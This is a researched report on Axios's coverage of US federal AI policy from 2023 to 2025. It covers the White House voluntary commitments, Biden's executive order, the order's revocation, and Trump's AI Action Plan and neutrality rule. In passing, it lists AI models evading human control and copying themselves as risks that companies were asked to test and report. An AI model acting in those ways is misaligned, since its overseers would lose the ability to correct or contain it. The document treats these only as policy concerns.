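# Ina Fried's reporting on U.S. federal AI policy under Biden and Trump

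## Ina Fried's role at Axios and who writes its AI policy coverage

Ina Fried is the chief technology correspondent at Axios, an American news site, and co-writes AI+, its weekday newsletter on artificial intelligence. AI+ has covered federal AI policy since it began in July 2023, first under Joe Biden and then under Donald Trump. Colleagues wrote much of that coverage, so identifying Fried's own views on the policy requires checking who wrote each piece.

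Federal AI policy has come in several legal forms. A voluntary commitment is a company's public pledge to the government, with no legal penalty if the company breaks it. An executive order is a president's directive to federal agencies, which a later president can revoke. Preemption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Preemption was still in dispute in June 2026, when Axios (2026) published a scoop by two of its policy reporters, Ashley Gold and Maria Curi, that the White House was negotiating a bill to override state AI laws.

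### From Login to AI+

Fried spent a decade at CNET covering Microsoft and Apple, among other subjects, according to the World Economic Forum's speaker profile *Ina Turpen Fried*. Fried then covered mobile technology at All Things Digital and later at Recode, as a senior editor, before joining Axios.

At Axios, Fried wrote Login, a daily technology newsletter whose first issue, on March 13, 2017, featured an interview with Bill Gates about Microsoft's work in AI. In the last issue, on July 14, 2023, Axios (2023) told subscribers that Login would become AI+ the following Monday and promised new features, including one on the conflicts that arise as AI runs into political, social and economic forces. The first big policy story came four days after the relaunch, when seven AI companies gave the White House their voluntary commitments.

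The farewell issue also contains one of Fried's few general statements about the job. Fried described loving technology and said that writing about it means tempering that enthusiasm with an awareness of the harm it can do, such as isolating people or automating human biases. Fried also acknowledged past hype. Login had written a lot about 5G, which had yet to change much, and Gates had talked up virtual reality in that first interview. Fried then introduced Ryan Heath as a partner on the new newsletter.

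Fried has shared authorship of AI+ with Madison Mills since early 2026. In February, *Mills to cover AI for Axios* (Roush, 2026) reported that Axios had made Mills a senior AI reporter and co-author of the newsletter, on a team with Fried, Gold and Curi. In late March, the Axios staff biography *Ina Fried* still described Fried as the chief technology correspondent who "authors" AI+. Both names headed the newsletter that autumn, and the two took turns writing the greeting. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026), sent on October 2, opens "Mady here", and *Longevity meets AI* (Fried and Mills, 2026), sent on October 8, opens "Ina here". On November 24, Axios cofounder Mike Allen still called Mills the "co-author" of AI+ in his morning newsletter, *AI employees sound alarm* (Allen, 2026), but did not name the other author.

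### How an issue comes together

The October 30, 2023, issue reached subscribers a few hours before Biden signed his executive order on AI. It opened with the words "Ina here" and listed its length as 1,260 words, or four and a half minutes of reading (Axios, 2023). It then announced an online event about internet access in rural America, with Gold and Curi as hosts.

The lead item, under the standing headline "1 big thing", previewed the order and its requirement that developers of the most powerful AI systems share test results with the government. Its first sentence ends with a credit to Curi and Gold, who worked from a White House fact sheet and an unnamed senior administration official. Sam Sabin, another Axios reporter, wrote the next item, on hackers in the Israel-Hamas war. Kia Kokalitcheva wrote the third, about a television writer who uses ChatGPT to make sense of his health insurance.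 A list of short news links and a joke about Halloween in the 1980s followed. Megan Morrone and Scott Rosenberg edited the issue, and Bryan McBournie was its copy editor.

Eight writers and editors worked on the newsletter published on the day of the Biden administration's largest action on AI. None of its three full items was Fried's, and it contained no policy reporting under Fried's name. Fried presumably wrote the opening greeting, and perhaps the links and the joke.

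The greeting doesn't reliably show who wrote the items in an issue. Heath opened the May 7, 2024, issue from Washington, and Axios (2024) noted in the first line that it was a media partner of an AI expo there run by Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project. Some items in the early issues carry no credit, and the text doesn't show whether the person who signed the greeting wrote them. By October 2026, Axios was printing a separate byline above each item, which resolved the problem.

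### Who covers policy

The division of labour was visible within weeks of the launch. The September 20, 2023 issue led with Fried's advice to newsrooms on using AI (Axios, 2023). In the policy item below it, Heath reported that Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman who had sat on OpenAI's board, had become the first candidate in his party's presidential primary to publish an AI plan, and that he wanted the government to license the most advanced models. Six weeks later, Curi and Gold covered the executive order.

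The pattern was much the same three years later. On October 2, 2026, Curi wrote the lead story, about researchers inside OpenAI and its rivals who were pushing their employers toward accepting regulation. Fried contributed an interview that day with the head of the Wikimedia Foundation about falling traffic to Wikipedia, and on October 8 a report on a new Microsoft laptop with an Nvidia chip. Fried generally covers companies and their products while colleagues cover the government, but the two subjects overlap when a company story depends on a government decision. In March 2026, for example, Fried's byline was on a report that Nvidia was restarting production of its H200 chips for sale in China, which requires Washington's permission.

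Gold and Curi launched their own newsletter, *Axios AI+ Government*, on September 12, 2025. In the first issue, Gold and Curi (2025) promised a report every Friday on how lawmakers and regulators in the United States and abroad are shaping and using AI. A companion article, Axios' *The biggest AI policy challenges* (2025), listed some of the subjects they planned to cover, including elected officials' efforts to limit job losses, government procurement, and sensitive data. The article's reasoning for including procurement was that the government is the technology industry's biggest customer and that the firms that win its contracts end up setting standards for everyone else.

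The free newsletter started less than six weeks after *Axios’ Quiet Retreat* (Darcy, 2025) reported that Axios was closing Axios Pro: Policy, its paid subscription for policy news. So the newsletter, not AI+, was an obvious new outlet for reporting that a lobbyist might once have paid for.

A typical issue of AI+ Government covers legislation more heavily than anything in AI+. On March 27, 2026, Axios (2026) led the newsletter with Republican disagreements over a White House plan for a national AI law, followed by a court ruling in a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, an item on Meta's losses in court, and a guide to the week's bills. The credits list Mackenzie Weinger and David Nather as editors and do not mention Fried.

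The team has since changed. Axios' *Ashley Gold*, a staff biography from the spring of 2026, listed Gold as senior tech policy reporter and co-author of AI+ Government. Gold has now moved to Semafor, another news site, according to WorldPing's *Semafor Taps Ashley Gold For Key Role Covering Technology*, a short digest of a report in the trade publication Deadline. The move must have come after June 9, when Gold and Curi still shared the preemption scoop. Curi, whom Axios' *Maria Curi* lists as the newsletter's author, stayed on, and the September 4, 2026 issue said Curi had just returned from a G20 summit on innovation (Axios, 2026).

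### What the labels can tell a reader

Axios writes nearly everything in Smart Brevity, a house format of short paragraphs and bullet points grouped under bold labels such as "Why it matters", "Between the lines" or "Yes, but". Axios HQ, a separate company that grew out of Axios, sells the method to other organizations. Its help article *Understanding Smart Brevity®* gives the rule that the news and "Why it matters" always come first, on the theory that readers decide almost instantly whether to go on.

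The same label can introduce either fact or comment, though the labels appear to separate the two. Under "Why it matters" in the October 30 lead, Curi and Gold put a sentence from the White House fact sheet about how the order would push companies and agencies to develop AI responsibly. This was the administration's own account of why the order mattered, and they gave the source. In the Hurd story, Heath used the label for his own judgement that the candidate's stance was notable because of his "deep AI credentials". The March 2026 issue of AI+ Government went further, referring under the same heading to the administration's "loose AI playbook" without quoting anyone who considered it loose.

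The use of "Yes, but" varies just as much. The October 30 lead ends with one saying that executive orders can't replace legislation. Curi and Gold attribute the point to the Biden administration, which was asking Congress for a law, though it reads like a reporter's reservation about the order. In Heath's story, the label introduces the fact that Hurd had not topped 1% in national polls. "Between the lines" tends more toward interpretation. Heath used it to observe that even candidates from the technology industry had avoided specifics on AI, and Fried used it in October 2026 to explain the commercial thinking behind Microsoft's laptop.

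A writer in The New Republic who had worked with a similar template at Politico pointed out that requiring a "why it matters" in every story makes reporters supply one even when there is little to say. The writer is not neutral. He watched Politico copy a rival's style while his own section was closing, and he plainly loathes the results. His point still holds, and it limits what readers can infer from the labels. A reporter who calls a policy important may believe it or may have had to fill the slot, and an editor may have rewritten the line.

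Company policy makes Fried's own views even harder to infer. Axios has explained in its Finish Line newsletter that it has no opinion section, because readers find it confusing to separate opinion from news under one name, and that it asks all employees to keep their political leanings out of public view, including on social media. Because Axios requires Fried to stay silent on whether a policy is good, that silence is not evidence of indifference or assent.

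Axios uses the labels "Our thought bubble" and "My thought bubble" to mark a passage as the journalist's own view, as in Fried's piece of September 20, 2023. The New York Times was hiring an editor to lead its use of generative AI, and Fried wrote a first-person memo of advice to whoever got the job. Fried thought the technology was not ready to write whole articles, because it makes things up and cannot tell an expert from someone with an agenda, but was better suited to transcribing interviews or finding patterns in large archives. Fried also expected AI to give the big technology companies new ways to use publishers' work without sending them readers, and told newsrooms to be open with their audience about how they used it. Fried was giving an opinion on how journalists should use AI and did not discuss how the government should regulate it.

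A thought bubble in Fried's name can be treated as Fried's view. Any other label under Fried's byline can be treated as a news judgement that Fried made or at least accepted. A label in an item by Heath, Gold or Curi is not evidence of Fried's view or judgement, even when the issue opens with "Ina here".

### Money from the companies it covers

Axios has business dealings with two companies central to the AI policy story. On January 15, 2025, Axios (2025) reported that OpenAI would fund new Axios local newsrooms in four cities under a three-year deal. In return, OpenAI's ChatGPT could answer questions with summaries of Axios stories, with credit and links. Axios would also get to use OpenAI's technology to build its own products. VandeHei, the chief executive, and two colleagues told staff in a memo that Axios would not use the technology to report stories.

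The arrangement has since grown to thirteen local newsletters backed by OpenAI, according to Issie Lapowsky's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026). Lapowsky also reported that the deal lets OpenAI train its models on Axios's free coverage, which Axios's announcement had not mentioned. Neither company would say how much OpenAI is paying, or whether Axios has given up the right to sue.

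VandeHei seemed untroubled when Lapowsky asked about conflicts of interest. He said the contract is "silent" on editorial independence because both sides took it for granted, and that readers can decide for themselves whether the coverage is biased. His confidence has some basis. The money goes to local newsletters, while the national technology desk covers OpenAI and has reported at length on allegations that ChatGPT played a part in teenagers' suicides. Curi's lead of October 2, 2026, was also unfavourable to the company, describing a staff revolt and the firing of three employees.

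His second argument is weaker because readers can weigh a conflict only if they know about it. CJR found that Axios leaves the deal out of most of its OpenAI coverage unless the story is about media deals. Curi's lead, for example, does not mention the partnership. An Axios employee who spoke anonymously to Lapowsky said the lack of openness had caused some unease among reporters. OpenAI has been more open, and in March 2026 it published *How Axios uses AI to help deliver high-impact local journalism*, an interview with Axios's chief operating officer.

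Axios's tie to Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, involves the policy reporters more directly. Anthropic sponsored an Axios event on AI policy in Washington on March 24, 2026, where Curi and Gold interviewed Democratic congresswoman Deborah Ross about states' right to regulate AI. Axios named the sponsor in its write-up and put Anthropic's part of the programme under a separate heading. In that part, the company's head of economics advised policymakers in a conversation with Axios's publisher, not a reporter. Three days later, AI+ Government led with remarks from the same summit, followed by the news that a judge had sided with Anthropic against the Pentagon. Neither item mentioned that Anthropic had sponsored the event.

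## Coverage of Biden's voluntary commitments and executive order, 2023 to 2024

Leaders of seven companies went to the White House on July 21, 2023, to give the Biden administration voluntary commitments on AI safety. The companies were Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and the startup Inflection AI. The main report was Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge*, which Axios (2023) credited to Ryan Heath and Ashley Gold in Allen's morning newsletter.

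### What the companies promised

Heath and Gold reported that the companies would let outside experts test their products and would share what they learned about risks with one another and the government. The outside testing would include red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm. The companies would also protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it. They would develop watermarks or similar signals for AI-made content, study bias, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. Heath and Gold noted that the pledges included no action on issues such as privacy rights, disclosure of training data, payment for the copyrighted work in that data, and jobs.

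The two reporters objected that there were no metrics or benchmarks for judging whether a company had kept its pledges, and the White House could not give them a timeline for self-reporting or outside checks. They also thought the pledges fell well short of bills then before Congress and could become an excuse to move slowly on those bills. In a "thought bubble" comment, they compared the approach to the Obama administration's lenient approach to social media companies, a friendly relationship that later soured.

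An unnamed White House official told Allen that social media had shown the harm powerful technology can do without safeguards, and that government and industry now had to "move fast and fix things". Another official told reporters that the pledges did not remove the need for legislation. Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, told Allen on the record that the government needed legislation to gain the authority to hold companies to account and to make its actions last, but none of the officials offered a way to measure compliance.

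The criticism that the pledges slowed down Congress is hard to test. Congress had passed no broad AI law by the end of 2024, but that alone doesn't show that the pledges were the reason. The administration also went beyond the pledges. It was already working on an executive order when the companies signed them, and Biden issued the order three months later.

The companies had made general promises on two of the issues that Heath and Gold listed as missing. The commitments included "advancing privacy" and supporting training for workers, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The story also did not mention that the companies' promise to red-team excluded the chatbots they were already selling. Wang and colleagues pointed out that the July text applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the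 market, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.

The White House changed that wording in September 2023, so that the pledges covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) listed the new signatories as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Axios' *More tech companies take White House AI safety pledge* (2023) presented the second round as a sign of growing industry momentum. Apple joined in July 2024. Elon Musk's xAI never publicly signed, according to FedScoop, a government technology news site.

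### Fried's comment on corporate promises

Fried's colleagues did most of the interviews with officials. Two days before the announcement, Heath moderated a panel with Arati Prabhakar, the White House science director, and Google's Kent Walker, according to the programme for the Aspen Security Forum's *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Prabhakar told Axios at the forum that it was "a bad place to be in" for the government to have no way of knowing whether an AI product was safe. Allen interviewed Zients and his deputy, Bruce Reed.

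AI+'s coverage was sceptical from the first full week after the pledges. On July 25, Axios (2023) led the newsletter with a piece by Scott Rosenberg, who wrote that companies' pledges of responsibility would last only as long as their investors' cash. The next day's issue, which Fried opened, had an item by Heath on the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body that four of the seven signatories were founding. In it, Axios (2023) repeated the complaint that the pledges lacked concrete targets.

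Fried's clearest comment on such promises came four months later, after OpenAI's board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then taken him back. In an analysis in the November 27 issue (Axios, 2023), Fried and Rosenberg concluded that commitments by CEOs look less reliable when the CEOs can come and go so quickly, and that OpenAI's near-collapse could strengthen efforts to regulate the industry. They did not name the July pledges. Their conclusion, which appeared under the label "The bottom line" rather than in a thought bubble, is a news judgement and does not call for regulation.

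The point does apply to the July pledges, because a voluntary commitment depends on whoever runs the company. Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, attended the White House meeting and left for Microsoft eight months later. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, told Gold at Axios's AI summit in Washington on November 28 that OpenAI's turmoil showed the need for guardrails, since nobody could know who would be in charge next. Fried and Rosenberg had not drawn that conclusion. Axios (2023) reported the interview in an issue that Fried opened.

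### Did the companies keep their word?

A year after the announcement, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* described the companies' compliance as patchy. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed the companies for the website AI Lab Watch, told Transformer that most were technically meeting most commitments, though often weakly. OpenAI paid outsiders to report security flaws but excluded problems with its models. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk the commitments mention. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

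Wang and colleagues made a much fuller assessment. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the White House text, and applied them to all 16 signatories. They counted only evidence the companies themselves published by December 31, 2024. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team then settled the disagreements.

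The average score was 53%. The seven companies in the July story averaged 69%: OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon and Meta 67% each, and Inflection 37%. The September signatories scored between 37% and 53%. Apple, which had signed less than six months before the cutoff, scored lowest at 13%.

Scores varied even more between commitments. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Watermarking had the highest average, 92%, but many companies got those points automatically because they made no audio or image models. The eight that did averaged 84%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

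These grades measure disclosure. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about how it guards its model weights. A high score doesn't show whether a company acted because of the pledge or would have done the same without it.

The researchers' difficulty in grading supports Heath and Gold's first criticism better than the grades do. The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of 480 decisions, nearly a quarter, and the team named the pledges' ambiguous wording as a core reason. Meta's work with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. OpenAI earned full marks for its bug bounties, a programme Stein-Perlman had faulted months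 earlier. The company may have improved the programme in between, or the second set of graders may have been more lenient, and the White House text is too vague to determine which.

Wang and colleagues also confirmed that the administration had never created a mechanism to monitor the pledges, a gap Heath and Gold had noticed on the first day. The administration nevertheless obtained new voluntary commitments from AI developers and data providers to curb image-based sexual abuse, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year* (2024). Wang and colleagues thought these at least followed some of the advice they would have given.

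### What Biden's order required

Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, made some of the July voluntary commitments mandatory. In that day's AI+, Maria Curi and Gold reported that developers of the most powerful models would have to notify the government when training them and share the results of red-team tests. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the full text of the order in the Federal Register, explains how these requirements were to work.

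The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Biden directed the Commerce Department to use it within 90 days to demand reports from companies. A senior official told Curi and Gold that the administration had not told the industry about this enforcement mechanism in advance.

The duty applied to companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards.

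Such a company had to report its current and planned training, how it was protecting the training process and the model weights, who held the weights, and its red-team results. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, had 270 days to write testing guidelines. Until the guidelines were written, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on certain dangers, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication.

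The order's text is slightly weaker than the early coverage suggested. Curi and Gold, working from the White House fact sheet, wrote that companies would share results before releasing a model. The order's reporting section required companies to provide information "on an ongoing basis" and set no deadline tied to release. It also required companies to disclose test results but did not order them to run the tests. Two days later, Heath wrote that developers would have to report testing that was "robust, reliable, repeatable and standardized", but that phrase comes from the order's statement of principles.

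Officials can't easily tell in advance how dangerous a model will be, so the order used computing power as a stand-in until Commerce could write a better definition. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences.

A common rule of thumb gives the amount of computing in a training run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

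A token is a word or piece of a word in the training data. The six operations are roughly two for running each token through each parameter and four for working out how to correct that parameter afterwards. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would therefore need

6 × 10^12 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations,

which is 10% under the line. With 17 trillion tokens, the same model would need 1.02 × 10^26 and its developer would have to report it. The two versions would probably be about equally capable, and equally dangerous. The line was also high for its time. Heath reported, citing experts, that it would exclude nearly every AI service then available.

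Neither AI+ issue covered a second reporting duty, which applied to the owners of large computing clusters. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024), a summary for the legal site Lawfare, gave it equal standing with the first. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre, enough to perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days if fully used. Biden also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

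Most of the order concerned the government's own work. Curi and Gold listed guidance to landlords and federal contractors on discrimination by algorithms, support for privacy tools, easier visas for skilled immigrants, and standards for labelling AI-made content. An official compared the job to a decathlon, in which the government could not compete only in safety or only in privacy.

### Heath's analysis of the order

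On November 1, Axios (2023) led AI+ with Heath's account of what the order contained and lacked. The order set up no licensing system for the most advanced models, although Altman had endorsed one, and it banned no high-risk uses. It did not require companies to reveal their training data or the size of their models. It also gave no guidance on copyright in works made with AI, an issue Heath expected the courts to decide.

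Heath observed that nobody knew what the government could do if it disliked a company's test results. The order's text supports him, since the reporting section directed Commerce to collect the results but gave it no power to stop a release. Heath also reported that the government would compel technology companies to share results, yet wrote that the order depended in large part on their goodwill. Both statements can be true, because companies still decided how to respond to a bad result and, until the NIST guidelines arrived, which tests to run.

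In the same issue, Sam Sabin reported that some security experts thought policymakers were relying too heavily on red-teaming. Brian J. Chen of Data & Society, a research institute, told Sabin that red-teaming's popularity had pushed aside other methods, such as assessing an algorithm's effects on the people subject to it. The criticism also applied to the July pledges, which had relied on red-teaming.

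The longer web version, Axios' *What's in Biden's AI executive order*, adds a thought bubble saying that technology companies could live with the framework, even if it was more aggressive than some had hoped. It also warns that Biden's opponents or unhappy companies might challenge the order in court.

Both versions included a warning that a later president could reverse the order, and ended with a forecast that, unless Congress could unite, the order would probably be the country's only AI law "for a long time". The warning proved more accurate than the forecast, as Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

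### How agencies carried it out

AI+ covered how agencies carried out the order, mostly through Curi and Gold, whose reporting went first to Axios Pro subscribers. Heath wrote the first long piece, in the November 27, 2023, issue, reporting that agencies were rushing to fill over 400 chief AI officer posts before the new year. The top government salary for the job, $212,100, was below the lowest private-sector salary in the jobs site Glassdoor's database.

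His deadline was too early. The White House budget office's guidance was still a draft in January, and agencies ultimately had until May 27, 2024, to appoint their officers. On May 29, Axios (2024) published Curi and Gold's report that 24 agencies had done so by then. The next day, AI+ ran a version without Curi and Gold's names that quoted several of the new officers (Axios, 2024). The National Science Foundation's officer said the hardest part was finding people with the right skills. Jules Polonetsky, head of the Future of Privacy Forum, warned that such posts could be "just for show" without real authority.

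In the January 12 issue (Axios, 2024), Gold and Curi reported that agencies already short of staff and funds faced dozens of deadlines. Their industry sources said NIST had the heaviest load, and it also had a maintenance backlog of nearly $900 million. The agency was charging companies $1,000 each to join its AI safety consortium, which sources saw as a way to offset costs. In February, Axios' *The latest AI executive order deadlines* (2024) added that a government shutdown could disrupt the work.

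The White House said agencies were meeting their deadlines. At the end of January, Axios (2024) reported that officials said they had completed every task due within 90 days, including using the Defense Production Act to compel reports from AI developers. A White House fact sheet archived by the American Presidency Project specified that the reports covered safety test results. In an unsigned item on April 30, Axios (2024) reported that agencies had hired more than 150 AI specialists and were still on schedule. Ben Buchanan, a White House science official, acknowledged that staff were doing this work on top of their existing jobs.

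Those progress reports relied heavily on the administration's own figures, and agencies often met a deadline just by publishing a framework or opening a public comment period. The AI+ items did not report what developers had told the government about their models or whether any test had gone badly, so the newsletter's 2024 updates did not answer Heath's question about the government's powers.

By December 5, 2024, a month after Trump's election, agencies had met more than 100 deadlines under Biden's executive order. In that day's unsigned lead story, Axios (2024) argued that much of this work would be difficult to reverse. It identified two places where Trump could overhaul the order, the reporting requirement for powerful models and the standards for the government's own AI purchases.

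## Coverage of the revocation and Trump's AI Action Plan, 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. His revocation order cancelled numerous Biden actions, according to the law firm King & Spalding's summary, *Trump Administration Early Executive Orders Signal Shift in AI Policy*. He left in place a separate Biden memorandum on AI and national security from late 2024, as the consultancy DGA Group noted in *AI Pulse* (2025).

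### What the revocation changed

The work agencies had already done under the order remained after its revocation, but Axios said in an unsigned article that it was unclear what Trump would have them do with that work. Axios also warned that the new chief AI officers might lose their jobs as Trump cut the federal workforce. The clearest loss was the requirement that developers report safety test results.

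Trump signed a replacement order on January 23. It gave officials 180 days to write an AI action plan and the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 60 days to revise its memos on how agencies use AI. The order's title referred to removing barriers to American leadership, but O'Brien and Parvini of the Associated Press noted in *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies* (2025) that the order named no specific barriers and instead directed officials to search for them.

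Axios overstated the scope of Trump's order when it reported that officials were to "review and freeze" any policies that came from Biden's order. Officials were to "suspend, revise, or rescind" actions that conflicted with the new policy, as the law firm Mintz explained in *President Trump Starts First Week with AI Executive Orders and Investments* (2025), so policies that didn't conflict could stay. The chief AI officers also remained, and by July the White House wanted to make their council the main place where agencies coordinate on AI.

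### Fried's week in Davos

Fried spent that week at the World Economic Forum in Davos, interviewing technology executives on stage, and AI+ gave the revocation little space. The January 21 newsletter (Axios, 2025) led with the price of office chatbots, then covered Trump's delay of the TikTok ban. It mentioned the revocation in two sentences in the list of short links, with a credit to Axios Pro.

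The next day, Axios (2025) led with a broader forecast of technology under Trump, predicting an era of "rail-free" AI. The newsletter version has no byline, but the web version, Axios' *Trump tech forecast* (2025), credits Scott Rosenberg. He wrote that Trump had given no sign that he saw an important role for government in regulating AI, except to ensure that nobody limited conservative voices. Six months later, Trump's only new demand on chatbot makers fell within that exception.

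The January 23 issue did not mention the revocation. On January 24, Axios (2025) put the replacement order second, below OpenAI's new web-browsing agent. The item ended with a comment that Trump had offered no alternative to Biden's order, only a study of how to advance innovation. The item is unsigned, so the comment can't be credited to Fried.

The reporting traceable to Fried in those four issues is about products and jobs. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief, told Fried that AI agents able to complete tasks for people were close. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's head, told Fried that the chief executives at Davos would be the last to manage an all-human workforce. Axios (2025) used his remark in a piece attacking the idea of "AI workers".

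### What companies wanted, and what they got

Axios's unsigned article on the revocation listed several early requests from industry. The venture capital firm a16z disliked Biden's use of computing power as the trigger for regulation because it thought this would make it hard for small companies to compete with large ones. It also wanted developers to be free to offer open-source models. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, wrote to Trump and congressional leaders that the most advanced models should undergo testing. BSA, a software trade group, asked for a national research strategy and an AI workforce.

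The White House then invited public comment on the plan and received more than 10,000 responses, according to R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google asked the White House to treat training on copyrighted work as fair use, which would let them use it without permission, Matteo Wong reported in The Atlantic.

AI+ previewed the plan on July 18. Its unsigned lead, based on two people briefed on the document, described a 20-page plan that was "largely about messaging a hands-off, pro-growth approach" (Axios, 2025). The sources expected three executive orders alongside it, on infrastructure, exports and "woke" AI, with David Sacks, Trump's AI and crypto adviser, leading the last. They were right about all three orders and about the plan mostly avoiding copyright.

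The White House released the plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), on July 23, a day after the 180-day deadline. It proposes more than 90 federal actions, so "messaging" was something of an understatement. But the plan is not formally binding, as Rubin, Damle and colleagues (2025) told their law firm's clients in *President Trump's AI Action Plan*, and many of the actions depend on agencies following through.

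Trump's AI Action Plan reflected all the January requests. In it, the White House backed open models, set no computing threshold, promised a national research plan and proposed training for workers. It also supported testing but did not require companies to do any. Critics and supporters agreed that the industry had benefited. The AI Now Institute's *Trump's Big Beautiful LLM* quotes Sarah Myers West as saying that the plan read like a wish list for Silicon Valley's big AI firms. The day after the plan's release, the White House published a page of industry praise, *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025).

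Anthropic was a partial exception. It welcomed parts of the plan but wanted strict export controls and transparency standards, according to Axios' *What we're hearing on the AI action plan* (2025). That roundup described "looser export controls" as a key part of the plan, which is misleading. The White House wanted to sell American AI to allies, but it proposed tighter restrictions on rivals such as China, including new controls on parts for chipmaking machines, closer checks on where advanced chips end up, and pressure on allies to adopt matching rules.

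### The July 24 story

Axios published its main analysis, *Trump's AI Action Plan gives AI industry lots to smile about* (2025), a day after the plan's release. The story also circulated under a blunter headline, preserved by an aggregator as *Trump's AI plans include a time bomb for tech companies*. Copies of the story carry no byline. Fried may have written it, but nothing confirms that, so its judgements can be credited only to Axios.

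According to the story, the plan gave the industry most of what it said it needed to compete with China but attached one dangerous condition. Agencies would buy only ideologically neutral AI, which would give the government a say in how chatbots handle contentious political subjects. Other governments might then make their own demands, leaving technology companies in endless conflicts with rulers who want to promote an agenda or silence dissent. As an early sign, Axios cited the Missouri attorney general's attempt to crack down on chatbots whose answers criticized Trump.

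In the same part of the plan as the neutrality rule, the White House told a Commerce Department centre to test Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. It clearly regarded a government's political line in a chatbot as a defect. The dispute is over whether the American neutrality rule removes such a line or adds one.

### How the neutrality rule works

In the plan, the White House recommended that agencies contract only with developers of leading language models who keep their models "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Trump made this mandatory the same day by signing "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", an order that bars agencies from buying language models that do not follow two principles. Fenwick's *Trump Administration Releases Sweeping AI Action Plan* gives the wording of both.

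"Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and admit uncertainty when evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

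Trump left the details to OMB, which had 120 days to write guidance. The order allows a company to meet the disclosure part of the neutrality principle by sharing documents such as its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. It also requires contracts to make the company pay for removing its model if an agency ends the contract over a breach.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, objected that neutrality was "an impossible, vague standard" that the administration could use as a weapon for its own ends. A vague standard is easier to abuse because a company can't point to a clear test it has passed.

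The language is vague. Peter Leroe-Muñoz of the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association that liked much of the plan, told Axios that the ambiguity would not help anyone comply. Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist and former US science envoy, told TechCrunch for *Trump's AI strategy trades guardrails for growth in race against China* that the only way to be neutral would be "literal non-engagement". Even that wouldn't necessarily satisfy the order, since a model that declines factual questions can hardly be called truth-seeking.

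Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, gave Axios a more practical example. A model that advises on future weather trends has to draw on climate science, which is politically contested in the United States. An agency could ask a model matching questions about the two parties and compare the tone of its replies, but this test works only when the two sides deserve similar answers. When the evidence favours one side, the truth-seeking principle requires the model to say so, and an official who dislikes the answer can call it partisan. The order provides no way to tell an accurate answer from a slanted one in such cases.

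The administration's case starts from the belief that chatbots already lean left, which O'Brien and Swenson of the Associated Press described in *Trump's 'AI Action Plan' ditches Biden guardrails, 'red tape'* (2025). On this view, developers added the political bias themselves, and the government is asking them to remove it. The order's best-known example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including America's founders, because its maker had put diversity ahead of accuracy. That was a real failure that a truth-seeking rule could reasonably address. In *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Sacks presented the policy as a way to avoid "Orwellian uses of AI."

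The example supports the truth-seeking principle better than the neutrality one. The order names DEI as a dogma and gives no example from the right, and an official called DEI the "main" target, according to FedScoop's *Trump AI plan and orders aim to deregulate, police bias* (2025). The order also calls DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI", as quoted in NTD's *Trump Releases AI Action Plan, Signs 3 Executive Orders*. Because its rule against partisan slant mentions only the other side's slant, companies have good reason to wonder how officials will apply it.

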